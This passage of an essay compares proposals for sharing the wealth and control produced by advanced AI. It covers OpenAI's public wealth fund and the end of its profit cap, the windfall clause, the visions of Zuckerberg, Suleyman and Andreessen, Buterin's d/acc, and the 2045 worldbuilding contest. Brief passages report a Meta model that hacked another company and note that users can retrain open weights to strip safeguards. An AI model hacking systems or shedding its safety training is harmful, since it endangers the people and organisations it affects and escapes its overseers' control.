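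Altman's reasoning holds for access, since scarce goods go to the highest bidders and a larger supply lets in people who can pay less. But it doesn't follow that those people will have an income. An office worker who loses her job to an AI system may be able to rent that system for a few dollars, but she has still lost her salary. Losey, who went through the essay paragraph by paragraph, objected that AI without careful regulation could widen the gap between rich and poor. He cited Federal Reserve figures from 2024 showing that the richest 1% of American households held 30.2% of the country's wealth and the richest 10% held 66.7%.

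In its economic blueprint for the United States, OpenAI (2025) similarly expected growth to spread the gains from AI, with software developers and "companies of all sizes" thriving and industry returning across the country.

Altman takes the argument about prices further in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), where he expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity once robots can build datacenters. He puts the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy the electricity for almost 20,000 queries. He says intelligence "too cheap to meter" is within reach.

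A seller with no rivals can charge far more than the cost of electricity, so Altman's forecast depends on either competition among developers or a developer that chooses to keep prices low. Cheap intelligence also can't lower every price. In 2021, Altman called land "one of the few truly finite assets" and expected its value to rise faster as people understood what AI would do, which was one reason to tax it. AI might make food and medicine cheaper for tenants in an expensive city while their rent goes up.

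In 2025, Altman expects "whole classes of jobs" to go away, but he thinks the world will be getting rich so fast that people can seriously consider policies that were impossible before. He doesn't name any of these policies. He predicts that society will adopt a new social contract gradually, and that people will find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. His 2021 essay suggests that taxes are more likely than the generosity of the rich to replace lost income. He still writes about policy in 2025, so it would be unfair to conclude that he has come to rely on generosity instead. The two essays leave open how lost income would be replaced.

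The 2025 essay does address who will hold the technology. Altman suggests that researchers first solve the alignment problem, which he defines as guaranteeing that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term. The second step is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". But a developer that completed the first step would already have the superintelligence, and would have to give up an enormous advantage to complete the second. Altman writes that the industry is building "a brain for the world" that will be easy for everyone to use. This relies on the benevolent-developer assumption, and he gives no reason to think that whoever builds superintelligence first will share it. The only outside restraint he proposes is a set of "broad bounds" on how people use AI, which society has yet to decide.

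Alex Komoroske, a software entrepreneur formerly of Google and Stripe, criticised this part of the essay in the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*. He argues that Altman writes about research and progress but leaves out how companies will distribute and control the results. He thinks the danger is an assistant that stores a person's memories and habits on its maker's computers, where the user can't fully inspect them. He writes that whoever controls that context controls the user. He expects the assistant to flatter its users, because its maker earns more by keeping people engaged than by helping them. He also predicts that memories and personalisation will lead to sponsored content, and then to small nudges that serve the company.

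Altman's own example of misaligned AI, social media feeds that keep people scrolling against their long-term wishes, supports Komoroske. Companies provide these feeds free to billions of people, so wide access evidently did not prevent the problem. Komoroske accepts that a few companies may have to own the largest models, because those models cost so much to build. He wants personal data kept separate from the models, so that people own their data, nobody else can read it, and they can take it to another provider. This would give users some real control, because they could leave a bad assistant without losing their history. They still couldn't decide what the next model does or share in its profits.

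### The fund OpenAI proposed in 2026

OpenAI published a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", on 6 April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it ranged from the tax system to the length of the working day, and that many readers' main question was how far to trust OpenAI's motives. The company describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on the page introducing the paper (OpenAI, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, 2026), and invites others to choose among them through the democratic process.

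The best-known idea is the public wealth fund. Gardels quotes the full passage on it in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares today. It could hold diversified, long-term assets in both AI companies and the much larger group of firms that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI doesn't specify where the first money or shares would come from, writing only that lawmakers and the industry should decide jointly how to "best seed the Fund".

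That sentence leaves open at least three possibilities. A law could require companies to contribute shares, as in Altman's 2021 plan. The government could buy shares at the market price, in which case taxpayers would pay for their own dividend. Or companies could donate them. Only the donation is voluntary redistribution, and OpenAI's wording doesn't favour any of the three. Under the removal test, a fund without voluntary giving has nothing to pay out unless Congress taxes companies or buys the shares.

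Elsewhere in the paper, OpenAI is clearer about making contributions mandatory. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls for higher capital gains taxes, among other measures, to pay for the social safety net. The safety net would therefore depend on taxes even if companies started the fund with donations.

OpenAI also made a narrower promise about access than Altman had a year earlier, when he wanted superintelligence itself to be widely available. The company now wrote that some systems may need to be controlled for safety, and that people should be able to benefit from AI economically without using the strongest systems. It said people should have AI that is useful, affordable and private. There is a good safety argument for restricting access, since a model that can help design a biological weapon shouldn't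 be open to everyone. But the public would then use weaker systems than the ones the developer or the government kept. OpenAI says in the same paper that it will have failed if AI ends up "controlled by, and benefiting only a few". A wealth fund could spread the benefits more widely without changing who controls AI.

### What a stake would pay

The dividend depends on the size of the stake. As an illustration, suppose one AI company is worth $1.75 trillion and the fund holds 5% of it, or $87.5 billion. The United States has about 265 million adults. If the fund sold its whole stake and divided the money, each adult would receive a single payment of roughly $330. If it kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value every year, each adult would receive about $13 a year.

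| Fund's stake in the company | Value | Per adult, if sold once | Per adult each year, at a 4% payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17.5 billion | $66 | $2.60 |
| 5% | $87.5 billion | $330 | $13 |
| 20% | $350 billion | $1,320 | $53 |
| 50% | $875 billion | $3,300 | $132 |

A real fund would hold more than one company. If AI companies worth $10 trillion in total each contributed 5%, the yearly payment would be about $75. The shares might also grow in value, and the payments with them. These amounts are far below the $13,500 Altman projected in 2021 because his original tax covered all large companies and all private land, and took a new 2.5% every year. That tax would raise about $44 billion a year from the same $1.75 trillion company, or $165 per adult, and would match the one-time 5% stake after about two years. A fund that paid out 4% would need about $89 trillion in assets to give each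 adult $13,500 a year, which is more than the $85 trillion that Altman's assumptions imply for all American companies a decade after his tax.

Prospect compares the fund with American wages, which totaled almost $12 trillion in 2024. Replacing even a small fraction of that pay would quickly cost more than the fund could earn. A fund that paid out 4% a year would need $3 trillion to replace 1% of wages, or $120 billion a year. If each company contributed a 5% stake, the contributing companies would have to be worth $60 trillion in total.

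Whoever sets the percentage therefore decides whether the fund pays people a token amount or a substantial income. A legislature could choose 20% and raise it later if unemployment rose. If the contribution is voluntary, the company sets the percentage and has little reason to make it high.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* traces the talks to 2025, when Altman reportedly first raised the idea, and reports that OpenAI could hand over shares to start a public wealth fund that paid American citizens directly. By July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, the company had discussed a 5% stake. Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852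 billion, 5% was worth about $42.6 billion. If that stake were sold and the money divided among 265 million adults, each would get $161. A 4% annual payout would instead give each adult a little over $6 a year.

The talks suggest that OpenAI had a gift in mind when it left open how the fund would be seeded, though a person familiar with the talks told Axios they were very preliminary. It is less clear how voluntary the gift would be. News of the offer came days after the government had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model, and a company that needs official goodwill to release its products isn't entirely free to refuse. Other developers might feel the same pressure once one had agreed.

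The stake would affect the government's judgment too. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that officials deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model would have a financial interest in the decision. Amodei wants governments to have the power to block unsafe models, but the government would then be a part-owner of the companies it regulates. A fund with independent managers would reduce the conflict of interest, but nobody had published terms that provided for one.

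Senator Bernie Sanders has also proposed an AI sovereign wealth fund. Fortune (2026) notes that his plan leaves open who would choose the companies, where the money would come from, and how the government would earn income from its shares. The fund could also lose money, because AI companies need a great deal of cash and have uncertain prospects. Fortune adds that public ownership doesn't by itself make a company pay for the disruption its products cause. These questions apply equally to OpenAI's fund.

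### Critics, a sympathetic reader and fourteen grants

Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls OpenAI's paper a "policymercial", advertising presented as policy. He objects that the fund would enrol every citizen in a kind of AI mutual fund and tie social programmes to the industry's success. If AI companies did badly, payments would fall, possibly in the same recession that made people need them. Citizens would also have a reason to oppose rules that lowered share prices.

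This objection grows stronger as the payments get larger and the fund becomes more useful. Nobody is likely to change their vote over $13 a year, but they might over a dividend that covered the rent. Spreading the investments would help, and OpenAI proposes to include many firms that only use AI. Paying the same amount each year and saving the surplus from good years would also help.

In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’*, Paul Nemitz (2026), a former director at the European Commission, observes that OpenAI's sentence about seeding frames the fund as a voluntary collaboration rather than a mandatory contribution. He sees a conflict of interest, because the companies with the most to gain from AI would help write the rules for sharing the gains. OpenAI compares its proposals to the Progressive Era and the New Deal, the American reform periods of the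 early twentieth century and the 1930s. Nemitz replies that workers and voters won those reforms against fierce corporate resistance, and that the reforms led to binding law.

Both critics also compare the paper with OpenAI's lobbying. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced AI, which the governor vetoed. Salvaggio finds several of the bill's provisions among OpenAI's later suggestions, including audits and incident reports. He also likens the public computing cluster that the bill provided for to the "Right to AI" that OpenAI now recommends. He allows that OpenAI may have shared the bill's general aims but objected to its details, or to a single state making such rules.

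This record is a good reason to doubt that OpenAI would support a strict version of its own ideas in a legislature. It is less relevant to the merits of the fund, because Congress could adopt the proposal and make contributions compulsory whatever OpenAI wanted. Nemitz describes the proposals as largely non-binding, which is truer of the fund than of the capital gains tax.

Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of *Noema*, is much more favourable. He expects technology companies to serve their own interests, but thinks OpenAI has filled a gap left by politicians, and he calls the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything policymakers have produced. He likes the fund because he thinks AI separates wealth from wages. If income goes increasingly to those who "own the robots", he argues, the public should own some of them. The richest 10% of Americans now own 93% of all shares.

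Gardels notes that OpenAI doesn't specify how to seed the fund, and he suggests using the 2.5% tax Altman proposed in 2021. With that tax, he writes, all citizens could share in the compounding returns. But OpenAI didn't repeat the tax proposal in 2026, and the July talks concerned a donation. His praise therefore applies to a stronger proposal than the one OpenAI made. He ends by asking politicians to turn the vision into policy that serves the general interest, which is close to what Nemitz wants.

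OpenAI had promised in April to pay for further research, and more than 400 people and organisations responded. In August it awarded grants to 14 projects, described in its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for OpenAI's models. They run for six months, with results due in 2027.

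Several of the grants deal directly with distribution. The Tax Foundation will study how AI could shift public revenue between taxes on wages, profits and capital gains. The European Centre for International Political Economy will compare forms of wider ownership, including employee ownership, pension funds and social wealth funds. The Centre for European Policy Studies will examine who receives the productivity gains in Europe, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Windfall Trust will expand its national working groups on economic policy and start an international one, which matters because OpenAI's fund would pay only citizens. Other grants fund work on subjects including hospital records in Brazil, parliamentary oversight in South Korea, biological risks and AI systems that improve themselves.

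OpenAI writes that technology companies should not make these choices alone. The range of recipients is consistent with that, although OpenAI chose which questions to fund. None of the 14 descriptions mentions what OpenAI should contribute to a public fund, though the comparison of ownership models and the tax study could both be relevant.

### The profit cap and its removal

OpenAI has already made one large promise to share profits, and the history of that promise is the best available test of how well such promises last. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors and employees could earn from it. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later ones. Everything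 above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

An early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap therefore had very little effect unless OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale, in which case most of the money would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each cap separately. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post that collects what is publicly known about the arrangement, cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had neither discussed nor acknowledged. At that rate the cap would double about every four years, and a cap of 100 times the investment would reach more than 3,800 times after two decades.

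OpenAI dropped the caps in its restructuring of 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. All shareholders now own ordinary stock, which rises in value without limit. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings at the time of the change:

| Shareholder | Share of the company |
|---|---|
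| OpenAI Foundation (the former nonprofit) | 26%, worth about $130 billion |
| Microsoft | about 27% |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% |

The foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the foundation will get "significant additional equity". OpenAI doesn't publish the number of shares, so outsiders can't work out how much of the gains from an extreme success the warrant would give the foundation.

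The foundation gave up the cap in exchange for a large, definite stake. If OpenAI becomes merely a very profitable company, the foundation may well end up richer than under the old rules. The public loses most if OpenAI earns the kind of fortune that Altman's essays describe, which is the scenario OpenAI designed the cap for. The foundation will then receive about a quarter of the gains plus whatever the warrant adds, instead of everything above the caps.

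The foundation kept formal control of the company. It appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. But seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board after the restructuring. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI said that within a year a second director would serve only on the foundation's board. If the mission conflicted with profits, directors who serve on both boards would have to overrule themselves. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI's 2026 paper recommends this kind of structure to other AI companies.

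In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, announced that the foundation would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to technical work to make society more resilient to AI. He gave no deadline for spending it. Even the foundation's whole $130 billion stake is modest measured against the mission, since it comes to about $16 for each of the world's eight billion people. Medical research can do more good than $16 in cash, but the directors choose the projects and nobody outside has a claim on the money. In that respect it is like the 80% of their wealth that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away.

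OpenAI wasn't entirely free to rewrite its promise. It spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Taylor says the company made several changes as a result. Their involvement gave the public some protection that a purely private pledge would have lacked.

### A promise made in advance

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) appeared the same year as OpenAI's cap and addresses a similar problem. It proposes that AI firms commit now to donate a significant part of any future profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, especially people harmed by the technology that earned it. The paper offers the clause to start debate, not as a complete solution.

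A firm gives up little by signing early, because it will probably never earn such profits, and signing lets it credibly show that it means to serve the common good. *Democratising AI* (2023), a paper on the different meanings of that phrase, presents the clause as a middle way among methods of sharing profits, and reports a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits. Signing is voluntary, but a firm that has signed is supposed to pay even if it no longer wants to.

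The low initial cost is also a weakness, because the promise becomes more expensive as a breakthrough becomes more likely, and the temptation to renegotiate grows. OpenAI's cap, for example, cost almost nothing in 2019. By October 2025, the value of the foundation's 26% stake implied that the company was worth about $500 billion, OpenAI needed to raise far more capital, and investors could get ordinary shares elsewhere. The nonprofit that stood to receive the returns above the cap agreed to give it up, and Altman sat on the nonprofit's board.

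A windfall clause would need a beneficiary that can sue and has no reason to release the firm from it, such as an independent trust or a public body. Even then, the clause would bind only the firms that signed it. A competitor that refused could offer its investors the whole windfall, so it would raise money more easily than firms that had signed.

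## Meta, Microsoft and the technology optimists: an AI for every person

Altman's fund and the windfall clause would pay people out of what AI companies earn. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wants to give people the AI itself. His essay *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025) criticises rivals who, he says, would automate all valuable work and leave humanity living "on a dole of its output". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, offers a cheap AI companion to everyone who wants one. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that markets would give rich and poor the same chatbot, just as both drink the same Coca-Cola.

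All three expect nearly universal access, but in each vision a company still runs the assistant.

| Vision | Who runs the servers | Who can change or withdraw the model | What the user can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg's personal superintelligence | Meta | Meta | The product, but not a change to it |
| Suleyman's AI companion | Microsoft | Microsoft, which also limits what it may do alone | The companion itself |
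| Andreessen's chatbot | Whichever company sells it | The seller | Any seller, if a rival offers something better |

### A personal assistant on Meta's machines

Zuckerberg wants people to direct superintelligence towards whatever they value in their own lives. He expects glasses that pick up what their wearer sees and hears to become a main computing device. He writes that Meta has the money and expertise to build the "massive infrastructure" this needs, and the will to deliver the technology to billions of people. Meta would choose the model, the price and what the glasses record, even though users would decide the assistant's tasks.

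In the 2025 essay, Zuckerberg states the benevolent-developer assumption without arguing for it, and he mentions no government, court or regulator that would restrain Meta. Under the removal test, if Meta did not have good intentions, everyone could still have an assistant, but it might steer people towards what Meta wanted to sell them.

A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Zuckerberg argued against that assumption, writing that hoping for an enlightened absolute power to provide for humanity has never led to safe outcomes. He bases safety on a "balance of power" instead. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counts that phrase 23 times and reports that the essay leaves out advertising, which is how Meta earns most of its money. The omission matters because the essay is about assistants that know their users intimately.

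Zuckerberg wants personal agents to have a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). At the time, Meta's policies let it train AI on nearly every conversation with its assistant, though it had recently added an incognito mode. A private mode would let users refuse surveillance, but Meta would decide whether to offer it and for how long. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* supports his aim of wider human agency but objects that "access is not power" when one of the world's largest platforms supplies the agent.

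Another critical response, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, treats the essay as a letter to shareholders, since a market of every person on Earth can justify any amount of spending. A commercial motive doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument about absolute power wrong, but the argument applies to Meta as much as to its rivals.

### Limits that Microsoft would choose

Suleyman is more worried about losing control of AI than Zuckerberg is. He uses "humanist superintelligence" to mean very advanced AI that always serves people, mostly in specific fields and with restricted autonomy. His main example is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge, while human doctors solve about 20% at most. A system that only diagnoses illness gives its owner less power than one that can do everything. But one company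 could own many specialised systems, and Microsoft would decide how specialised its own were.

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman welcomes oversight and asks "who gets to judge" whether developers are serving humanity, but he doesn't name a judge. Until somebody names one, the public has to trust Microsoft to hold back. He gives no reason to expect that it will, so this is another vision that assumes a benevolent developer without arguing for it.

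He recognizes that restraint might not last, because less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, so a careful company could lose to a careless one. He proposes that companies and governments coordinate, which also assumes that governments will cooperate. He explains why the world needs this coordination but not why it would happen.

Suleyman also expects AI to raise living standards across society. His emphasis on cheap companions and cheap energy suggests that low prices would spread the gains, with no need for voluntary redistribution. He doesn't propose a tax or ask for donations.

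### Andreessen's case for markets

Andreessen rejects the benevolent-developer assumption, and his argument doesn't depend on voluntary redistribution. He quotes Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence, and writes that markets work even if people are not "well intentioned". He argues that competition makes sellers improve their products and cut prices, and that each price cut works like a rise in income for buyers.

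He supports this with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that creators of technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, while the rest goes to society. That is a strong argument about past inventions, most of which faced competition, but it is less relevant to control. A developer that kept 2% of $100 trillion in value would have $2 trillion and could still decide what everyone's assistant was allowed to do.

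Andreessen also opposes a universal basic income, which he thinks would turn people into "zoo animals". He argues that people will always have work, because even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Amodei uses the same reasoning, but only for a transitional period. The principle guarantees that people will have useful work, but the work may not pay enough to cover their rent.

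This vision depends on continued competition. Andreessen counts monopolies among his enemies, but he also writes that markets prevent them, and he has no plan for a developer that gets too far ahead for others to catch. He relies on technologically strong democracies to protect against hostile states, and he also gives no argument for his claim that they "safeguard liberty and peace".

### Competition from chips to applications

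Together, Zuckerberg's and Andreessen's arguments make a reasonable case. If a user can choose between developers, she can leave one that treats her badly, so each developer has a selfish reason to treat her well. And if millions of people have strong AI of their own, no company or government can easily dominate them. Neither point assumes that developers are kind. But the user needs a choice at every layer she depends on, because a single chip supplier could dictate terms to everyone who builds on its chips.

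Buyers have some choice of chips. Meta has adapted one of its latest models to processors from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. All four companies are American, however, so the US government can restrict exports from all of them. Amodei's plan to deny chips to autocracies relies on this power.

Choice is narrower at the datacenter layer. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) points out that developers make AI more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity. AI has therefore moved into ever larger datacenters, and the few organisations that can afford them may capture most of the economic value. Competition among a few owners protects customers from high prices better than it protects them from a government that pressures all of the owners at once.

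Fortune (2025) reports that until late 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. Once the restriction ended, Suleyman set up a team to build superintelligence. Andreessen could fairly cite this as an example of a market attracting a new competitor, though few other newcomers have Microsoft's resources.

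A small firm can build an application such as an AI tutor or a legal assistant, and customers can switch to another. But if the firm rents its model from a frontier developer, it can lose access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Customers may also hesitate to leave a service that holds years of their memories, a worry Komoroske raised about centralised assistants.

Competition is strongest where users can see it, and weaker in the layers underneath. Open weights could change this most for trained models.

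### What Meta has opened

Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models, but in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that the company might retreat from openness. In August 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta would resume releasing some open models. It began with the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026).

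A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Some Muse models have open weights, but Meta has not promised to open all of them. The licence lets many developers use Muse Spark Open for free but limits commercial use.

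The best argument for open weights is the shutdown of Fable 5, which Anthropic's customers could do nothing about. Neither Meta nor a government could switch off Muse Spark Open in the same way, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them. They can also retrain the model for their own purposes and keep their conversations on their own machines.

People who cannot run the model themselves benefit too. Seven hosting companies offered it on the day of release, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices can use the same model through another. A critic in AJC's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open source approach on AI* (2026) says that shared access also helps people defend voting and benefits systems against AI hackers. But he thinks only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones, and he wants as much competition as possible.

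Few people can afford the hardware needed for the independence that open weights offer. Running Muse Spark Open at home takes two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 816 of the 1,024 gigabytes. The machines read about 42 gigabytes for each token, or fragment of a word, at 1,200 gigabytes a second, so if they work in turn they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, but it is a tiny fraction of what a datacenter running millions of copies can produce, so a household still has far less power than a frontier developer.

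A company can shut down a dangerous model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have made. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before the August essay. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and says it met the company's thresholds for release, but users who can retrain a model can also try to remove its safeguards. Suleyman's hope of containing superintelligence permanently, even from "crazy garage tinkerers", is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights of the strongest systems.

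Meta also decides whether to publish its next model. If it stopped, other developers might fill the gap, as the Chinese company DeepSeek has done with its own open models. Lasting dispersal therefore requires at least one strong developer to keep finding it worthwhile to give its models away, whether or not Meta is benevolent.

### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen within weeks. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but doubts that the pursuit of profit will lead to the right kinds. He fears that the tools that let OpenAI serve 100 million customers with 500 employees would also let 500 people, or a board of five, rule a country. Amodei later made the same point about too few people having control.

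Buterin also asked people online whether they would rather see a dangerous technology monopolised or delayed by ten years. His followers don't represent the public well, but large majorities chose delay on three platforms, whichever of three possible monopolists he named.

He calls his alternative d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Developers would speed up technologies that protect people without giving more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) aims for safety "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'", which rejects the assumption that developers are benevolent. Foresight writers have since built a scenario on the idea.

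He illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042. Pocket air testers detect the virus, and medical facilities anywhere can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people wear masks when their testers find the virus and stay home if infected, and the outbreak fades. A woman with an immune condition could rely on an open-source assistant that runs on her own device and recommends only restaurants with clean air. No company can withdraw it or change it without her consent.

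Buterin would object to Zuckerberg's plan for a different reason from most critics. He thinks that spreading powerful AI without strengthening defences invites either catastrophe or a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. He doesn't think keeping model weights private would solve this for long, because he expects whatever runs on a supercomputer today to run on a laptop in about five years. In his view, the lasting answer to misuse has to be better computer security, protection against disease and ways to recognise manipulation.

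Those defences take time to build. Buterin suggests gaining a year or two in an emergency by making industrial AI chips stop working unless three major international bodies all sign an approval each week. The aim would be to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%. Approval would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. But although the plan is meant to disperse control, any one of the three bodies could halt frontier AI everywhere by refusing to sign.

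The scheme also assumes that governments will cooperate. Buterin argues that limiting everyone equally is better than one country dominating the rest, but gives little reason to expect governments to agree, and observes in the same essay that the world is becoming less cooperative.

Funding is another difficulty. Buterin notes that companies keep the leading projects in most d/acc fields proprietary, because minimising central control makes many ordinary business models hard to use. He wants new ways to fund work that benefits everyone, and asks the cryptocurrency community to help pay for it. His approach relies partly on voluntary giving, though he argues for such giving and proposes methods for deciding which projects to fund.

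*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc works only if builders restrict themselves to technologies that meet Buterin's criteria and other people keep rewarding them with approval long after today's supporters are dead. Culture tends to follow incentives, and a dangerous product may pay better. Buterin's answer is legal liability. If the owners of hacked computers had to pay for the damage an AI did with them, they would invest in security out of self-interest. He concedes that lawsuits would not restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

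Liability needs courts strong enough to enforce it, so even d/acc relies on some central authority. Alex Chalmers acknowledges this in the argument summarised in *The concentration of power in AI labs*. He thinks decentralisation works only inside a framework that coordinates local groups, sets boundaries and intervenes when something goes wrong, and he wants constitutional limits on whoever intervenes.

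## Foresight contests and expert workshops

Unlike Zuckerberg and Buterin, who each decided what a good future should contain, people who enter a foresight contest or join an expert workshop answer questions that somebody else wrote. The organiser often settles part of the answer in advance. In 2022, for example, the Future of Life Institute offered prizes for visions of 2045, but entrants had to assume that no major war had happened by then. The World Economic Forum published six good economic futures in 2021, and in 2025 the Foresight Institute published two possible routes to 2035.

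### The Future of Life Institute's 2045

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded, is best known for its work on catastrophic risks from technology. Its contest was in worldbuilding, the craft novelists and screenwriters use to invent detailed, consistent settings. FLI paid for the prizes, which it advertised as worth more than $100,000 in total, with $20,000 for the winner. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* reports a turnout of 144 teams, with 352 members from 44 countries.

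Every entrant had to accept the same conditions for 2045:

- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at least five years old.
- AI is changing one part of the economy after another, and technology in general is improving fast.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept a "steady, if uneasy, power equilibrium".
- India, Africa and South America are rising quickly.
- Humanity has avoided major wars and every other worldwide disaster.
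- Society is not a dystopia, and people have good reason for hope.

Each team wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045 and two short stories about a day in someone's life, and made a picture, video or piece of music. Teams also answered 14 questions, most in under 250 words. The Future of Life Institute asked them how AGI had stayed "safe and controlled", and whether there was one AI system far more powerful than the rest, a few top systems, or many. It also asked how the world had avoided arms races and wars, who held decision-making power in the three big powers, and how equally the world shared its wealth.

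FLI asked entrants to explain the peace it had stipulated, but a team could do so by describing three equally strong systems, without saying who owned them or who could switch them off. FLI also didn't ask directly how the United States, the European Union and China had stayed evenly matched, though its question about arms races gave entrants an opportunity to explain this.

FLI gave several reasons for insisting on a good outcome. It thought that films and news coverage dwell on dystopias, and that people can't steer technology towards a good future they have never pictured. It hoped to find collaborators and policy ideas to investigate and promote. It also wanted better ways to talk about risk, because vivid pictures of disaster can make people react to the possibility of harm, however unlikely, and oppose a technology outright. In January 2022 FLI added a note explaining that the conditions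 were meant to make entrants work out how to avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives.

### How the winners explain the peace

Mako Yass won first prize with "To Light". In *Imagine*, a Future of Life Institute interview about his entry, he describes tests that reveal what an AI system really expects to happen once it is free to act. In the interviewer's example, researchers report that a new system expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads to a global alliance, whose members build a safe AGI together in secure virtual spaces. That AGI eventually hands control back to humanity.

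Yass gives countries a selfish reason to cooperate, since they would all die in the disaster the test predicts. This is a better argument than an appeal to goodwill, but a government could still distrust the test or believe that its own system was the safe one. Yass also relies on virtual reality, which he suggests might make an arms race impossible, though he isn't sure. By 2037 the average user in his world wears lightweight glasses for almost 90% of waking hours and meets people from rival organisations as easily as colleagues.

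Every person in "To Light" receives an equal share of humanity's future resources. Yass says he doesn't know exactly how this would work. He hopes that equal shares and excellent financial advice for everyone would keep the distribution fair, perhaps without further redistribution. In the interview he doesn't explain who would persuade or force today's owners to accept the first division.

"Peace Through Prophecy", which shared second prize, begins with a different kind of near-disaster. Jackson Wagner, one of its three creators, outlines the story in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*. American and Chinese forces come to depend on AI systems that neither side fully understands. The systems interpret sensor data and move troops so fast that each country thinks the other is invading. The two countries narrowly avoid war, and all countries then sign an accord that centralises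 research on AI safety and suppresses AI development elsewhere. The accord also sets rules to stop the system of nations from being "too upended" and economies from becoming spectacularly unequal.

Wagner's accord comes closer than Yass's alliance to explaining FLI's balance of power, because the countries that sign it are trying to preserve the existing order. He also suggests that countries may agree to fair terms more easily because nobody will know in advance which of them will benefit most from AI. But somebody has to inspect laboratories and punish violations, and whoever runs the central project will control the strongest AI in the world.

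A team of seven Cambridge academics shared second prize for "Core Central", a much more centralised world in which a supercomputer under Antarctica directs continental and regional systems that help to administer most of the planet. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), a summary published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where several of the team worked, describes a United Nations agency that checks that the central system takes account of many cultures' values. The AI itself created this agency. The summary does not mention any power to overrule the system or shut it down, and without one the agency could only advise.

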